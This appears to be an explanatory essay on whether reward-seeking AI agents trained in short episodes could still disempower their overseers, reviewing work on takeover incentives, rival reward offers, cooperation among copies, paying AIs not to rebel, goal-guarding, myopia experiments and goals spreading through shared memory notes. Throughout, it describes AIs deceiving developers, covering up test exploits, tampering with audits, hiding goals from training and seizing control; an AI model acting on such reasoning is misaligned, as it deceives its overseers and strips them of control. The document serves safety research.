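The final result has to be trustworthy, because otherwise the model could give any answer that its later forecasts would agree with. This makes the method least reliable for predicting an AI takeover. If the model expects hostile AIs to control the rewards afterwards, its last forecast will be the one those AIs would reward, and its earlier forecasts will be chosen to match. Arun therefore recommends the method for questions that people can settle well before any takeover.

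A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. In one of Arun's examples, several AI companies ask a model whether their competitors will stay cautious. The model predicts a race, and each company speeds up in response, which makes the forecast accurate. The problem could become much worse if the model acts in the world between forecasts, since it could then help bring about what it predicted.

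Arun warns against using these forecasts as a reward for training another agent on long tasks. For example, if the forecasts predict whether an agent will look safe in a later audit, training the agent to raise them could teach it to tamper with the audit.

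## Why might an agent that values only the current episode still disempower its overseers?

An on-episode reward-seeker, an AI that wants only high reward in the current episode, could still have a reason to disempower its overseers if the episode lasts long enough, if people can change its reward later, if somebody else offers to reward it, or if AIs in many episodes work together. Some of these cases fit the idea of an on-episode goal less well than others.

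### A takeover that fits inside the episode

An agent that values only the current episode can still have a motive to disempower its overseers if it can take control early in the episode and collect the higher reward before the episode ends, as in the earlier threshold calculation. How much time it has depends on what counts as an episode. Alex Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in January 2026, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current action.

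By this definition, an episode need not match a conversation or a working session. If a model writes a program and then receives a separate reward for finding mistakes in it, the writing and the checking are two episodes. If a hundred copies of the model work on parts of a project and all receive the same score for the result, their sessions form one episode.

An AI that receives its reward after building a single training environment probably won't have time to disempower anyone irreversibly, but it could have months if it thinks of its entire deployment as one episode. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Mallen, May 2026) therefore suggests giving these AIs small tasks. An AI told to advance the frontier of AI capabilities has more to gain from undermining control than one told to make a single stage of training more efficient on a small budget. But splitting work among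 many separate agents would make them coordinate less well, much as bureaucracy makes human organisations less efficient.

The agent only has to stop people from lowering its score before the episode ends, which may not require taking over the world. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If honest work earns 0.6, breaking a rule earns 1, and detection subtracts 1, then breaking the rule earns more on average whenever the chance of detection is below 40 per cent. Baum argues that in such cases training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles, and applies this argument to the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack.

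Control that an agent seizes for a short-term purpose can also outlast that purpose. If an on-episode reward-seeker locks people out of a data centre to protect this afternoon's score, it has no particular reason to let them back in tomorrow. It wouldn't, however, have a motive to build something that would give it power only in ten years.

### Rewards that people can change later

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Mallen, Redwood Research, March 2026) retells Ajeya Cotra's 2022 scenario in which a powerful AI called Alex takes over. Alex has drives for things like reward, approval and continued existence, and sometimes works against its developers to get more of them. The developers catch and penalise some of this, which trains Alex to be more careful about what they might catch but doesn't improve its motives. The developers carry on because they want Alex's work,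 and eventually Alex is confident enough to seize permanent control.

An AI might want permanent control for the sake of one episode's reward because that reward can change after the episode ends. Developers who learn months later that a model deceived them might lower its original reward and train it on the corrected figure. If they do this as a policy, training favours actions whose reward stays high after every correction. The agent then has a reason to control the record for as long as anyone might edit it.

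Suppose honest work on a task earns 0.6. Deception earns 1, but each month the developers have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it and changing the score to 0. If the score becomes final after a month, deception has an expected value of 0.95. If they can change it for two years, that falls to 0.29, so honesty is better. But an agent with a 70 per cent chance of taking permanent control of the record could expect 0.7 from deceiving the developers and then seizing it. The long review period that deters agents unable to control the record therefore gives more capable agents a motive to seize it.

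Whether this goes beyond an on-episode goal depends on what the agent counts as reward. Redwood Research describes an AI that values the number the training algorithm uses to update it. This AI would overwrite that number if it could, even if the logged score stayed low. Its motive ends once the update has happened, unless it expects developers to correct the number and train on the episode again. An AI that values the final recorded reward has a motive with no fixed end, which is the same difficulty as with the memory cell in BoMAI. The two kinds of AI behave alike as long as nobody edits a reward.

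People disagree about whether training would make a model care about the recorded reward. Those who think it would argue that training selects for high reward after all corrections. If a model ever took control of the data centre and raised its own rewards for that episode, training on those rewards would reinforce everything it had done to take control.

The argument against this scenario is that training mostly reinforces shorter-term motives, such as making people happy, not harming them, and avoiding actions they would later dislike. A takeover would go against many of these motives to serve the others. Those who take the scenario seriously can accept that short-term motives might prevent a takeover, since the outcome depends on the details of training.

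Late corrections are probably rare too, which weakens the case that training would favor a model that values the final record. If developers revise one reward in 10,000, a model that cares only about the original score will do almost as well in training as one that cares about the final record.

In an appendix on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra describes evidence that would probably change her views considerably. Researchers would first show that a model has a capability, such as recognising the colour red. They would then describe training that seems to encourage its use, such as rewarding the model for approaching red objects, and predict that the model would still not use it. She would want many such demonstrations across domains. In her scenario, the relevant capability is the model's understanding of how people set and edit its rewards.

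### Promises of reward from somebody else

If rewards can arrive late, they could come from someone other than the developers. A rival company or another AI could promise to reward a model for helping it gain power. Redwood Research thinks the model would probably believe the promise if whoever made it seemed capable of winning, because rewarding an AI takes so few resources.

The rival might not have to contact the model. Mallen's February 2026 post *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* and Redwood Research both outline the concern that whoever ends up in power might look back at what AIs did and reward those that helped. A model that expects this has a reason to help the side it thinks will win.

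Suppose developers give a model a reward of 0.8 for refusing to help a rival and 0 for helping. If the rival wins, it raises the reward of every model that helped to 1. If the rival leaves the other models' rewards unchanged, the model can expect more reward from helping only if it thinks the rival has more than an 80 per cent chance of winning. If the rival also cuts the rewards of models that refused to 0, the threshold falls to about 44 per cent. Whether the model helps then depends largely on who it expects to control the record of its reward.

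This offer works only on a model that values reward arriving after the episode, possibly years later. Redwood Research counts AIs that help with a takeover for this reason as schemers, meaning AIs that behave well in training to gain power later. An agent that gives no weight to anything after the episode would ignore the offer.

Carlsmith has noted a more speculative possibility that could affect even a myopic agent. The agent might believe that it is in a simulation run by a future AI that has already taken over and that rewards simulated agents for working towards a takeover. The agent would then expect the reward within its current episode.

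I would not give much weight to distant promises without a reason for the winner to keep them.

A winner could reward the model for past help using few resources, but once it has power it gains little by doing so, unless it has bound itself to or wants a reputation for keeping its word. Different possible winners would also want different things, and the model may not know whom to please. A direct offer from an identifiable rival avoids much of this uncertainty. Redwood Research calls the version without any contact plausible but quite uncertain, and expects it to matter most in high-stakes work, where many parties would want to influence the model's decisions.

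One remedy it suggests is to train copies of a model in situations that look identical, using reward functions designed by different people. Developers would deploy only the copy trained on their own rewards, hoping it would not respond to anyone else's.

### Selfish episodes that work together

One episode may be too short for a takeover, but a company can run thousands at once. Redwood Research uses the term "outcome enforcement" for the possibility that capable AIs would disempower people to guarantee an outcome, even one people could easily have given them. People are unpredictable, especially when the balance of power is in upheaval, so a sufficiently capable AI might find force more reliable than trusting them. Redwood Research shares some of the scepticism about whether such an unambitious goal would directly motivate an AI to take over the entire world.

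Even if a takeover would benefit the agent in every episode, each agent may prefer to leave the work to the others. Suppose the agents in 1,000 episodes each expect a reward of 0.9 under human control and 0.99 after a successful joint takeover. If one agent's help raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, helping raises its own expected reward by only 0.00009. It would lose more than this by neglecting its own task even slightly.

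An AI with longer-term ambitions could get around this by promising extra reward to agents that help during their episodes. This would work only if the takeover succeeded before those episodes ended, or if the agents valued rewards that arrive later. Copies of the same model might also reason so similarly that each expects the others to choose as it does. A copy with that expectation would compare 0.99 with 0.9, and would help if the takeover seemed likely enough to succeed.

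Agents in episodes that run at the same time therefore don't need goals beyond the current episode to cooperate. They would need such goals to cooperate over a longer period, because an agent whose episode has already ended gains nothing from a later takeover unless its reward can still change. Redwood Research thinks sufficiently capable AIs could probably find a way to cooperate, though it describes its analysis as speculative.

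### Why these agents may still be safer

Redwood Research considers reward-seekers notably safer than schemers. A schemer may want control of the whole world's resources, whereas many reward-seekers want something developers can provide using very few resources. A satisfied reward-seeker would have little reason to risk what it has for slightly more.

Copies of an on-episode reward-seeker in separate episodes also have little loyalty to one another. Each would report another copy's misbehaviour if that raised its own reward, so developers could use one copy to monitor another. This protection weakens if the monitor expects no reward for reporting, or expects the other copy to take over and reward its silence.

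Training could make agents even more selfish. Redwood Research describes an agent that values only the rewards credited to its current action, and suggests that developers could use MONA to produce one. Developers could then set the approval reward to zero on real tasks and give every action credit for the final reward, so that the agent would still do ordinary work well. Taking over with one action would be nearly impossible, and cooperation might be harder between actions than between episodes. But this does little to reassure Redwood Research, which considers the arguments that cooperation is difficult "very fragile".

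On-episode reward-seekers are also likely to reveal themselves early because, unlike schemers, they have no reason to wait for a better opportunity. Redwood Research therefore expects developers to see strong evidence of some kind of misalignment before these agents become dangerous.

Developers could look for this evidence with what Redwood Research calls honest tests. They would truthfully offer an AI full control of its weights and training inside an isolated container, and see whether it set its own reward to the maximum. An on-episode reward-seeker would have a reason to accept even if it knew the developers would then not deploy it. But it might not believe the offer, particularly if developers had penalised earlier versions for accepting.

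Developers also have to respond well to what they find. Redwood Research points out that developers in a race may have to choose between deploying a visibly misaligned model, training against the warning signs, and losing the race. Training against the signs could hide the motive or replace it with a longer-term one.

### Giving the agent what it wants

If an agent's unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy, developers could satisfy them. Redwood Research compares such preferences to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person, although almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat. The proposal is to give AIs nearly everything they want that takes few resources to provide, as long as developers don't catch them undermining control.

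In a simplified version of Cotra's scenario, the AI, Alex, would not give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for any option with more than a 1 per cent chance of a reward of 0. It wants the developers to compute a training update using its reward, but doesn't care whether they deploy the updated model. The developers can therefore give it a reward of 1 after every task without changing the model they use. They add a small bonus for good work, and withhold the reward if they catch Alex undermining their control.

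To find the right payment for a real AI, developers would offer it a choice on an actual task between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a 1 per cent chance of some neutral outcome. They would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two, then repeat the experiment on other kinds of task.

If 1 stands for the best cheap outcome and 0 for the neutral one, the payment is worth 0.99. An AI with only cheap preferences should then attempt a takeover only if

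chance of success > 0.99 × chance that developers keep their promise

An AI that is 95 per cent sure its developers will pay it for cooperating would need a chance of success above about 94 per cent before it tried to disempower its overseers. If it is only 50 per cent sure, a chance of about 50 per cent is enough. If there were no payment, an AI that expected a reward of just 0.3 from cooperating would accept a 30 per cent chance.

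The payment gives an agent less reason to take over within a long episode, and leaves agents in separate episodes with little to gain by cooperating. It is less effective against a rival that can edit rewards. In the earlier example, increasing the developers' reward from 0.8 to 0.99 raises the threshold for helping the rival from 80 to 99 per cent if the rival leaves other models' rewards alone. If the rival would cut them to 0, the threshold rises only from 44 to about 50 per cent.

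Redwood Research accepts that the proposal would not keep a vastly superhuman AI under control, because such an AI could be almost certain of success. A weaker AI might also overestimate its chances. An AI could reasonably doubt developers' promises because developers have so much influence over what it believes. Developers would therefore need to build a record of keeping their promises.

The AI may also have preferences that are hard to satisfy. If 90 per cent of its motivation is easy to satisfy and 10 per cent is a desire for power, then once the easy part is satisfied, the desire for power could drive its behaviour, although the AI would still not want to lose its payments. Some preferences only look easy to satisfy. For example, an AI might want reward because it expects the resulting training to give it long-term influence.

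Finding out what an AI wants is another obstacle. Mallen tried a version of the experiment on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He offered it a choice between a $50 charity donation, with $5 more for good work, and a 90 per cent chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. By his account, the model reluctantly chose the donation in one trial and rejected both options in the other. It generally denied having preferences of its own. Such denials are hard to interpret, since a model might deny having preferences if it thinks developers would disapprove of them.

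A satisfied AI might also work less hard. Developers could train it to work harder, but a reward that is easy to provide might then no longer satisfy it. However, an AI that no longer needs a high score might do better work on tasks that people can't easily check. Redwood Research therefore thinks the proposal is most promising for early AIs that largely want to help with safety research and can't yet take over.

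Developers could also try to shape the preference in advance. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving the model a relatively safe desire for high scores before reinforcement learning begins. If the model then games its reward, training might strengthen this desire instead of a more dangerous one, and developers could satisfy that desire when they use the model.

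Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training resource-seeking AIs to value each additional amount of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would choose a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. Developers could then often pay it a modest amount not to rebel, even if a successful rebellion would bring it much more.

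## Does training in separate episodes produce an agent that values only the current one?

An AI that wants reward only in the current episode is easier to satisfy and to test than one with longer ambitions. Training in short episodes doesn't guarantee that developers will get such a limited AI. They could instead get a beyond-episode reward-seeker, which also wants reward in other episodes, for example for every copy that shares its weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). It would still have a motive to protect its reward channel after the episode ended.

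### Goals that earn the same score

Suppose two tidying robots have the same skills, but one wants a high score today and the other wants high scores every day. The staff mess up the room each night, and nothing a robot does on Monday affects the score it can get on Tuesday. Both robots get the best score they can each day, so training adjusts them in the same way. Tuesday's score never enters the update for Monday's actions, so training neither rewards nor punishes caring on Monday about Tuesday's score.

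Suppose a robot can spend the last hour of Monday hiding a photograph of a clean floor for use on Tuesday. The robot that cares about every day does this, and loses the 0.6 it would have earned by vacuuming. Training then makes hiding photographs less likely. For Carlsmith, the most basic argument against expecting beyond-episode goals is that training never directly pushes a model towards them, and penalises them whenever they lead the model to give up reward in the current episode. The argument doesn't apply to a beyond-episode goal that never leads to such a sacrifice.

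Evolution is a precedent for a process producing goals that extend further into the future than the process can select for. Carlsmith points out that natural selection has been running for only a few billion years and can't respond to what happens a trillion years from now, yet some people care about what happens then.

The same uncertainty affects other features of a model's goal. *Scheming AIs* describes a hypothetical model that learns in 2023 to do whatever the 2023 reward process would score highly, and keeps this goal in 2024. This would be fairly convenient for its developers, because the model would have less reason to interfere with the process that actually scores it. While the scoring stays the same, the model behaves just like one that wants a high score from whatever process is in use. But once developers change the scoring, training penalises the model for following the old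 standard, so Carlsmith thinks this goal is less likely than wanting a high score from the current process.

### Two ideas of an episode

Whether training penalises a long-term goal depends on which consequences affect the updates, and these may not match what developers call an episode. Carlsmith uses "intuitive episode" for a natural-seeming unit, such as a chess game or a conversation, at the end of which developers give a reward. His "incentivized episode" is the period after an action that training actively punishes the model for ignoring. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because no update could depend on anything after 1 July.

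The two often coincide, especially when the environment resets after each reward, but developers can't assume that they do. A language model, for example, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but training encourages it to prepare for later tokens, because the standard design lets calculations at one token help with later ones. Anyone who called each token an episode would therefore be wrong to conclude that training never pushes the model to plan beyond the current one.

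Carlsmith tentatively thinks that at least some training methods need not reinforce a habit of giving up a little reward in one episode to gain much more in the next, even if the model knows about the opportunity. He is responding to the objection that training would reinforce this habit because the model earns more reward overall.

### The button

*Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post on whether short-sighted agents would be safe, describes an environment that illustrates this. An agent can either press a button or not. Pressing it gives a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next.

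| What the agent wants | Value of pressing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in this episode | 1 | Press |
| Reward in all episodes | 1 − 10 = −9 | Refrain |
| Reward in this episode, with the next one weighted by w | 1 − 10w | Press if w is below 0.1 |
| That nobody presses the button in this episode | Negative | Refrain |

Refraining has the same structure as one kind of deception, in which a model gives up reward now to pursue its own aims later. The post therefore favors agents that reliably press. The last row shows why a short horizon doesn't guarantee this. For any sequence of actions, some short-sighted goal would produce it, so knowing that an agent is myopic doesn't tell us what it will do.

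Training that treats each episode separately teaches an agent to press. If the agent pressed last time, it receives −10 in this episode whatever it does now, so the penalty doesn't change which choice is better, and pressing still earns 1 more than refraining. Over 100 episodes, an agent that always presses earns 1 in the first and −9 in each of the other 99, a total of −890, while an agent that always refrains earns 0. The developers would see the average reward fall even though the training was working as designed.

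An agent that wants only its own reward might still refrain from pressing if it expects the agent in the previous episode to reason as it does. If both press, it gets −9, and if both refrain, it gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's would refrain if doing so lowered its estimate of the chance that its predecessor had pressed by at least 10 percentage points. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of a choice, would press because its predecessor has already acted.

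An agent's uncertainty about its place in the sequence could have a similar effect. Suppose pressing takes 10 units from every agent after step 1,000, possibly including the one that presses. Even a short-sighted agent then has a reason not to press if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it has passed step 1,000. Similarly, a model that can't tell whether it is still in training might behave well in case it is.

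Training works against at least the first kind of reasoning, since an agent that refrains for its predecessor's sake earns 1 less than it could have. *Non-myopia stories*, a later post that collects explanations of how an AI might come to care about more than its current episode, makes the same point but adds that training can't correct a model it no longer updates. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests deliberately giving agents a "dumb decision theory", so that they never cooperate with copies of themselves and never doubt where they are. A commenter doubted that developers could shape an AI's beliefs this precisely, and thought it would be about as hard as aligning the AI.

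### Selection across episodes

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether very simple agents trained only on immediate reward would ignore later reward. It used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
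| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Compared with cooperating, defecting always raises the current reward by half a unit but lowers the next step's reward by a whole unit. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, so an agent that trained as intended should defect.

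With an ordinary training method, agents almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With this loop, many agents learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and the intervals were short.

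An agent that cooperates with probability c earns (c − 1)/2 per step on average, so more cooperative agents score higher. The outer loop therefore copies them, even though each update inside the loop still pushes the agents towards defecting. The designers had changed neither the rewards nor the discount factor.

The researchers got a similar result without any outer loop by using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80–90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly received the reward of −0.5 that follows two defections or the reward of 0 that follows two cooperations. This made cooperating look about as good as defecting, so the agent behaved as if it looked ahead even though it never did.

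As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then went to the next agent to arrive instead of the one that had cooperated. Cooperation fell to nearly its original level in most cases, though it still reached 20 per cent with ten agents and the shortest interval.

The remedy failed in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender. The recommender had to predict what users would click, but its choices also changed their interests and influenced who kept using the service. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit their influence on users.

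These experiments show that setting γ to 0 is not enough to make an agent behave myopically. They provide little evidence about how often the problem would occur in a large language model, because the prisoner's dilemma agents had just two actions and the researchers built in a strong incentive to cooperate. Developers of language models run an informal outer loop when they compare training runs and keep the best settings. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that this could also select for longer-term goals, but considers the effect fairly weak. A team that keeps the best of 16 runs makes one choice among 16 models, while each run may involve thousands of updates to every weight. The outer loop also has no effect on how far a model's goals reach if its episodes are completely isolated, because it then has nothing to select.

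### Other ways to acquire a longer-term goal

*Non-myopia stories* describes an AI that collects stamps and receives its reward at the end of each day. The AI might come to care about later days because "maximise stamps" is a simpler goal than "maximise stamps until 11.59 tonight". One commenter ranked this the most likely of the post's explanations. The argument favours goals with no time limit, but it doesn't favour long limits over short ones. Carlsmith doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month".

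A language model could also pick up a longer-term goal by imitation. It has learned to continue text written by people with plans for the future, and a request to run a business as a famous entrepreneur might lead it to adopt that person's ambitions. The goal could disappear when the role ends, so imitation seems more worrying for a model that plays one character for a long time.

Rewarding a model for predicted benefits could also teach it to pursue distant outcomes. Richard Ngo raised a similar objection to the approval used in MONA. If a programmer scores each new software feature by how many users she thinks it will attract, a model could earn high scores by forecasting user growth itself and choosing the features that raise its forecast.

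Carlsmith adds that the programmer's forecasts would be a rough guide to the goals the model had learned. She might foresee that its work would help the company over three years but miss the harm it would do to others. A reward based on the actual results could distinguish work that did such harm from work that didn't. Rewarding the model on her forecasts leaves more room for it to learn a long-term goal that she didn't intend.

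Training could also produce a longer-term goal in a model that starts with the wrong short-term one. Suppose the stamp collector wants only blue stamps in the current episode. It passes up other colours, so it earns less reward than it could. If it came to want blue stamps forever, it would have a reason to collect every colour during training, because this would keep training from changing its goal and let it pursue blue stamps later. It would then earn more reward, so training could favour the longer-term goal. *Non-myopia stories* argues that extending the goal in time might be easier than replacing it with the right one.

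This argument assumes a model that already understands its training well. Training also works through many small changes, so a slight concern for the future would have to alter the model's behaviour straight away to earn any extra reward. If only a strong concern would make the model hide its goal, training might correct the goal before that concern developed.

### Whose reward does the model want?

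Most of these explanations apply to any goal. A model that wants reward also needs some idea of whose reward it wants. It might want the reward given in this conversation, to every copy that shares its weights, or to every model with the same name.

Training on text probably encourages a model to think of itself as all of its copies before reinforcement learning begins. People write about "Claude" or "ChatGPT" as one thing, although thousands of copies may be running at once. Developers also train models to have a consistent character, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude aims to give it a stable identity. If a model learns to identify with the whole set of copies before it learns to want reward, it may want reward for all of them.

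Reinforcement learning might not change this. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a forum post that treats training as a process that selects for behaviour, argues that an AI that wants reward for itself and an AI that wants long-term power can both earn the highest possible score. Which of them training produces then depends partly on the tendencies the model started with. Long-term goals have an advantage because a great many of them would lead a model to seek reward as a step towards something else, but a model with short-term motives can act faster because it skips the reasoning that connects today's score to distant aims.

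### When episodes affect one another

Training can affect how far a model's goal extends beyond the current episode if what the model does in one episode affects reward in others. In confession training, for example, a model completes a task, and in a separate episode it earns reward for honestly reporting what it did. Suppose it passed the task by exploiting a flaw in the tests. An honest confession earns a reward of 1, and a cover-up earns 0. If the developers learn of the flaw, they will fix it, and the model's copies will lose 0.4 of reward in each of ten later episodes.

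A model that values only the current episode confesses and earns a reward of 1. A model that also values its copies' reward covers up and earns 0, because confessing would lose the copies 4. Training then makes covering up less likely.

Shared projects could have the same effect. If several copies work on one program and each receives a score for its own part, a copy that neglects its part to help the others will score lower. A model might also leave hints for later episodes or try to alter the program that will score those episodes. This takes effort away from the current task, and a monitor might catch it, so on average it reduces the model's reward in the current episode even if it helps in later ones.

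Most reinforcement learning for language models has so far used isolated tasks, which exert little or no pressure of this kind. A model could keep a beyond-episode goal through such training without trying to hide it. The pressure should grow as developers train more models in groups, which they have reason to do because group work is useful and several proposed safety methods, including debate, depend on it. But if every copy receives the same score for the whole project, a model loses no reward by helping another copy, and training no longer discourages it from valuing the others' reward.

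### Keeping a goal by hiding it

Penalising a cover-up in training could change what the model wants or only how it pursues it. A model that still values its copies' reward might start confessing because it realises that training would otherwise change that goal. Doing what training rewards in order to protect one's current goals is called goal-guarding.

In the confession example, a cover-up gains the copies 4 units of reward and loses the model 1, a net gain of 3. Suppose it also carries a 1 per cent chance that training will remove the model's concern for its copies. If that concern would lead to 1,000 more units of reward over the coming years, the expected loss is 10, so the model confesses. If the model cares about all its copies but only until the end of the week, that concern may be worth only 100 units. The expected loss is then 1, so the model covers up. Training is therefore more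 likely to correct models whose goals extend only a little beyond the episode than those with very long-term goals.

Goal-guarding would probably be difficult for a reward-seeker. The model has to understand how training would change it, plan around this and avoid mistakes, and training may alter its goal before it has learned to do so. It would also have to resist opportunities to help its copies, which come up throughout training. An AI that wanted to fill the world with paperclips would have no opportunities to pursue its goal during training, so it could concentrate on earning reward.

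Training may also need to make only a small change. Wanting reward for this episode and wanting it for every copy of the model are nearly the same motive, and a slightly different idea of "self" would turn one into the other. If a model has only a weak sense of who it is, training might narrow its concern to the current episode fairly easily.

A model that mostly wants reward in the current episode could also begin to care slightly about other episodes. It would lose nothing as long as it acted the same way, so it would have no particular reason to resist the change. The change could matter after training ends. Reward-seekers may also find goal-guarding easier than other AIs do, because they already pay close attention to how people score them.

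Developers' own tests may select for models that guard their goals. On-episode reward-seekers tend to reveal themselves in honest tests, while goal-guarding models have a reason to pass. Suppose training produces an on-episode reward-seeker 70 per cent of the time and a goal-guarding model 30 per cent of the time. If tests reject 80 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second, they will remove many misaligned models, but 63 per cent of those that pass will be the more dangerous, goal-guarding kind. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* therefore includes developers' decisions in its account of selection.

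For reward-seekers deployed in the near future, one tentative estimate from March 2026 is a 55 per cent chance that they value only the current episode, a 25 per cent chance that they seek reward beyond it and guard their goals, and a 20 per cent chance that they seek reward beyond it but don't guard their goals. The reasons given are that models will not soon be very good at guarding their goals, that their sense of self is probably easy to change, and that some training episodes will interact.

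The odds are personal judgements, but a 45 per cent chance of a goal that reaches beyond the episode is far too high for developers to rely on short episodes alone. Real models also may not fit neatly into any of the three groups. *Scheming AIs* points out that one model could combine several motives, so it might care mostly about the current score and a little about its copies' scores.

### Which traits spread in training

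Until recently, people argued about these pressures almost entirely in words. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe them with an equation that biologists use to track natural selection. If a response shows the same amount of a trait before and after an update, then

change in the trait's average level = covariance of w and s

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and w is the factor by which the update multiplies that response's probability. The covariance is positive if w tends to be larger for responses that show the trait more strongly. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's responses show some trait. If an update multiplies their probability by 0.96 and that of all other responses by 1.01, the share falls to 19.2 per cent. If it multiplies both by the same factor, the share stays at 20 per cent.

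This makes the argument about the two robots more precise. When episodes are isolated, caring about other episodes changes neither the model's responses nor its reward, so selection should, on average, neither strengthen nor weaken that concern. Confession training makes cover-ups rarer because they earn less reward. But a model that guards its goal confesses like any other, so training no longer has a difference in behavior to act on.

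A trait can also spread without earning any reward if it tends to occur in responses that score well for another reason. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. They then tested whether it would follow wrong suggestions.

| How often the suggestion was right in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
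|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0 of 3 |
| 25 per cent | 0 of 3 |
| 50 per cent | 1 of 3 |
| 75 per cent | 2 of 3 |
| 90 per cent | 2 of 3 |

With four possible answers, a suggestion that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a guess. The tendency to follow suggestions spread only when they were right more often than a guess, and even then only in some of the runs. The equation matched the measured changes to within 0.016 on average.

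Another experiment tracked 15 features of a model's internal activity while it learned to solve word problems. Features initially associated with high reward generally became stronger, and those associated with low reward became weaker. Five features with almost no initial connection to reward stayed close to their original levels overall, though some changed temporarily.

A beyond-episode goal might hitchhike in this way. If the responses that show the most careful planning also tend to show concern for later episodes, rewarding the planning would spread the concern too. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if the reward were entirely correct. The equation can't predict whether it will happen, because it only accounts for changes between one version of a model and the next. Using the equation also requires measuring the trait, which is difficult when a model has a reason to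 hide it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and has been tested on several training set-ups. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

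Suppose a model receives 10,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind of task gets 100 chances to grow stronger, while a tendency to work out what the grader wants could get all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, similarly concluded from a simple mathematical model that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking requires the variety to increase by roughly the same factor.

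Both results concern whether a model comes to seek reward, but they don't show whether it seeks reward only for the current episode or for its copies in other episodes too. Wanting a high score in the current episode works in every environment, and so does wanting high scores for every copy. More varied training strengthens both desires unless some of the environments let one episode affect another. A model trained on 100 kinds of isolated coding task might therefore seek reward as strongly as one trained on 100 kinds of shared project, but it would have had much less pressure to stop caring about its copies' scores.

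## Does a short horizon last as agents gain memory, longer tasks and more ability?

Suppose training produces what the developers hoped for, an agent that values only reward in the current episode. After release, thousands of copies may run for months, reading notes left by earlier copies, taking on larger jobs and perhaps receiving further training. Any of this could change what the agent values, so its behaviour in a test before release may be a poor guide to its behaviour six months later.

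### How one copy's goal could spread

A coding assistant might maintain a firm's software and keep a file of notes for later sessions. In one session, it is told to move everything to a new database and comes to treat the move as something to protect for years. It writes in the notes that later sessions should keep the project going even if the managers lose interest. The next session reads this as part of its instructions, acts on it and adds a similar note.

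Redwood Research considers this kind of spread the most plausible way for AIs that a developer uses internally to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, though it rates all such routes as implausible for now. A copy first has to pick up an ambitious goal, which might happen by chance or because its task is ambitious. Models seem to misbehave more when they face huge or impossible tasks, perhaps because they can't succeed without cheating or lying. Lying can also make an agent look further ahead, since once it has covered up a problem, it has a reason to keep the cover-up hidden.

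The goal then has to reach other copies. An agent that wants something in ten years gains if more copies work towards it, so it has a reason to leave messages in memory files, chat channels or shared code. An agent that values only this afternoon's reward gains nothing from what tomorrow's copies want. Long-term goals therefore have an advantage in spreading, even if they start out very rare.

Redwood Research cites the chatbot Grok as a precedent. For a time, Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X after an accidental trait had spread by imitation. This shows only that some traits can spread this way, because a long-term plan is much harder to pass on than a name.

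The goal has to arise only once. If it arises in one session in a million, a developer running a million sessions a day has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing it on the first day. A test of 10,000 sessions before release would have had only a 1 per cent chance of including such a session.

The spread depends on how many further sessions each affected session converts. In a simplified illustration, if the average is 0.5, one case leads on average to two affected sessions, including the first. If the average is 1.2, the expected number of newly affected sessions grows by a fifth each round and reaches about 9,100 in the fiftieth. Many single cases would still die out by chance, but longer memories and more shared files are likely to raise the average.

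Continued training could also spread a long-term goal from one copy to the others. A copy with such a goal can do its assigned work well and earn a high reward. If developers train on that session, the update may strengthen the goal along with the good work, as can happen with other traits in ordinary training. Unlike a note, which developers can delete, the update changes the weights that every copy uses.

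Culture and natural selection both strongly shape human motives, but culture changes much faster. AI motives may change in a similar way once copies can remember and communicate reliably. So far, models have tended to lose coherence over very long runs, which probably limits the effect.

### When no reward is coming

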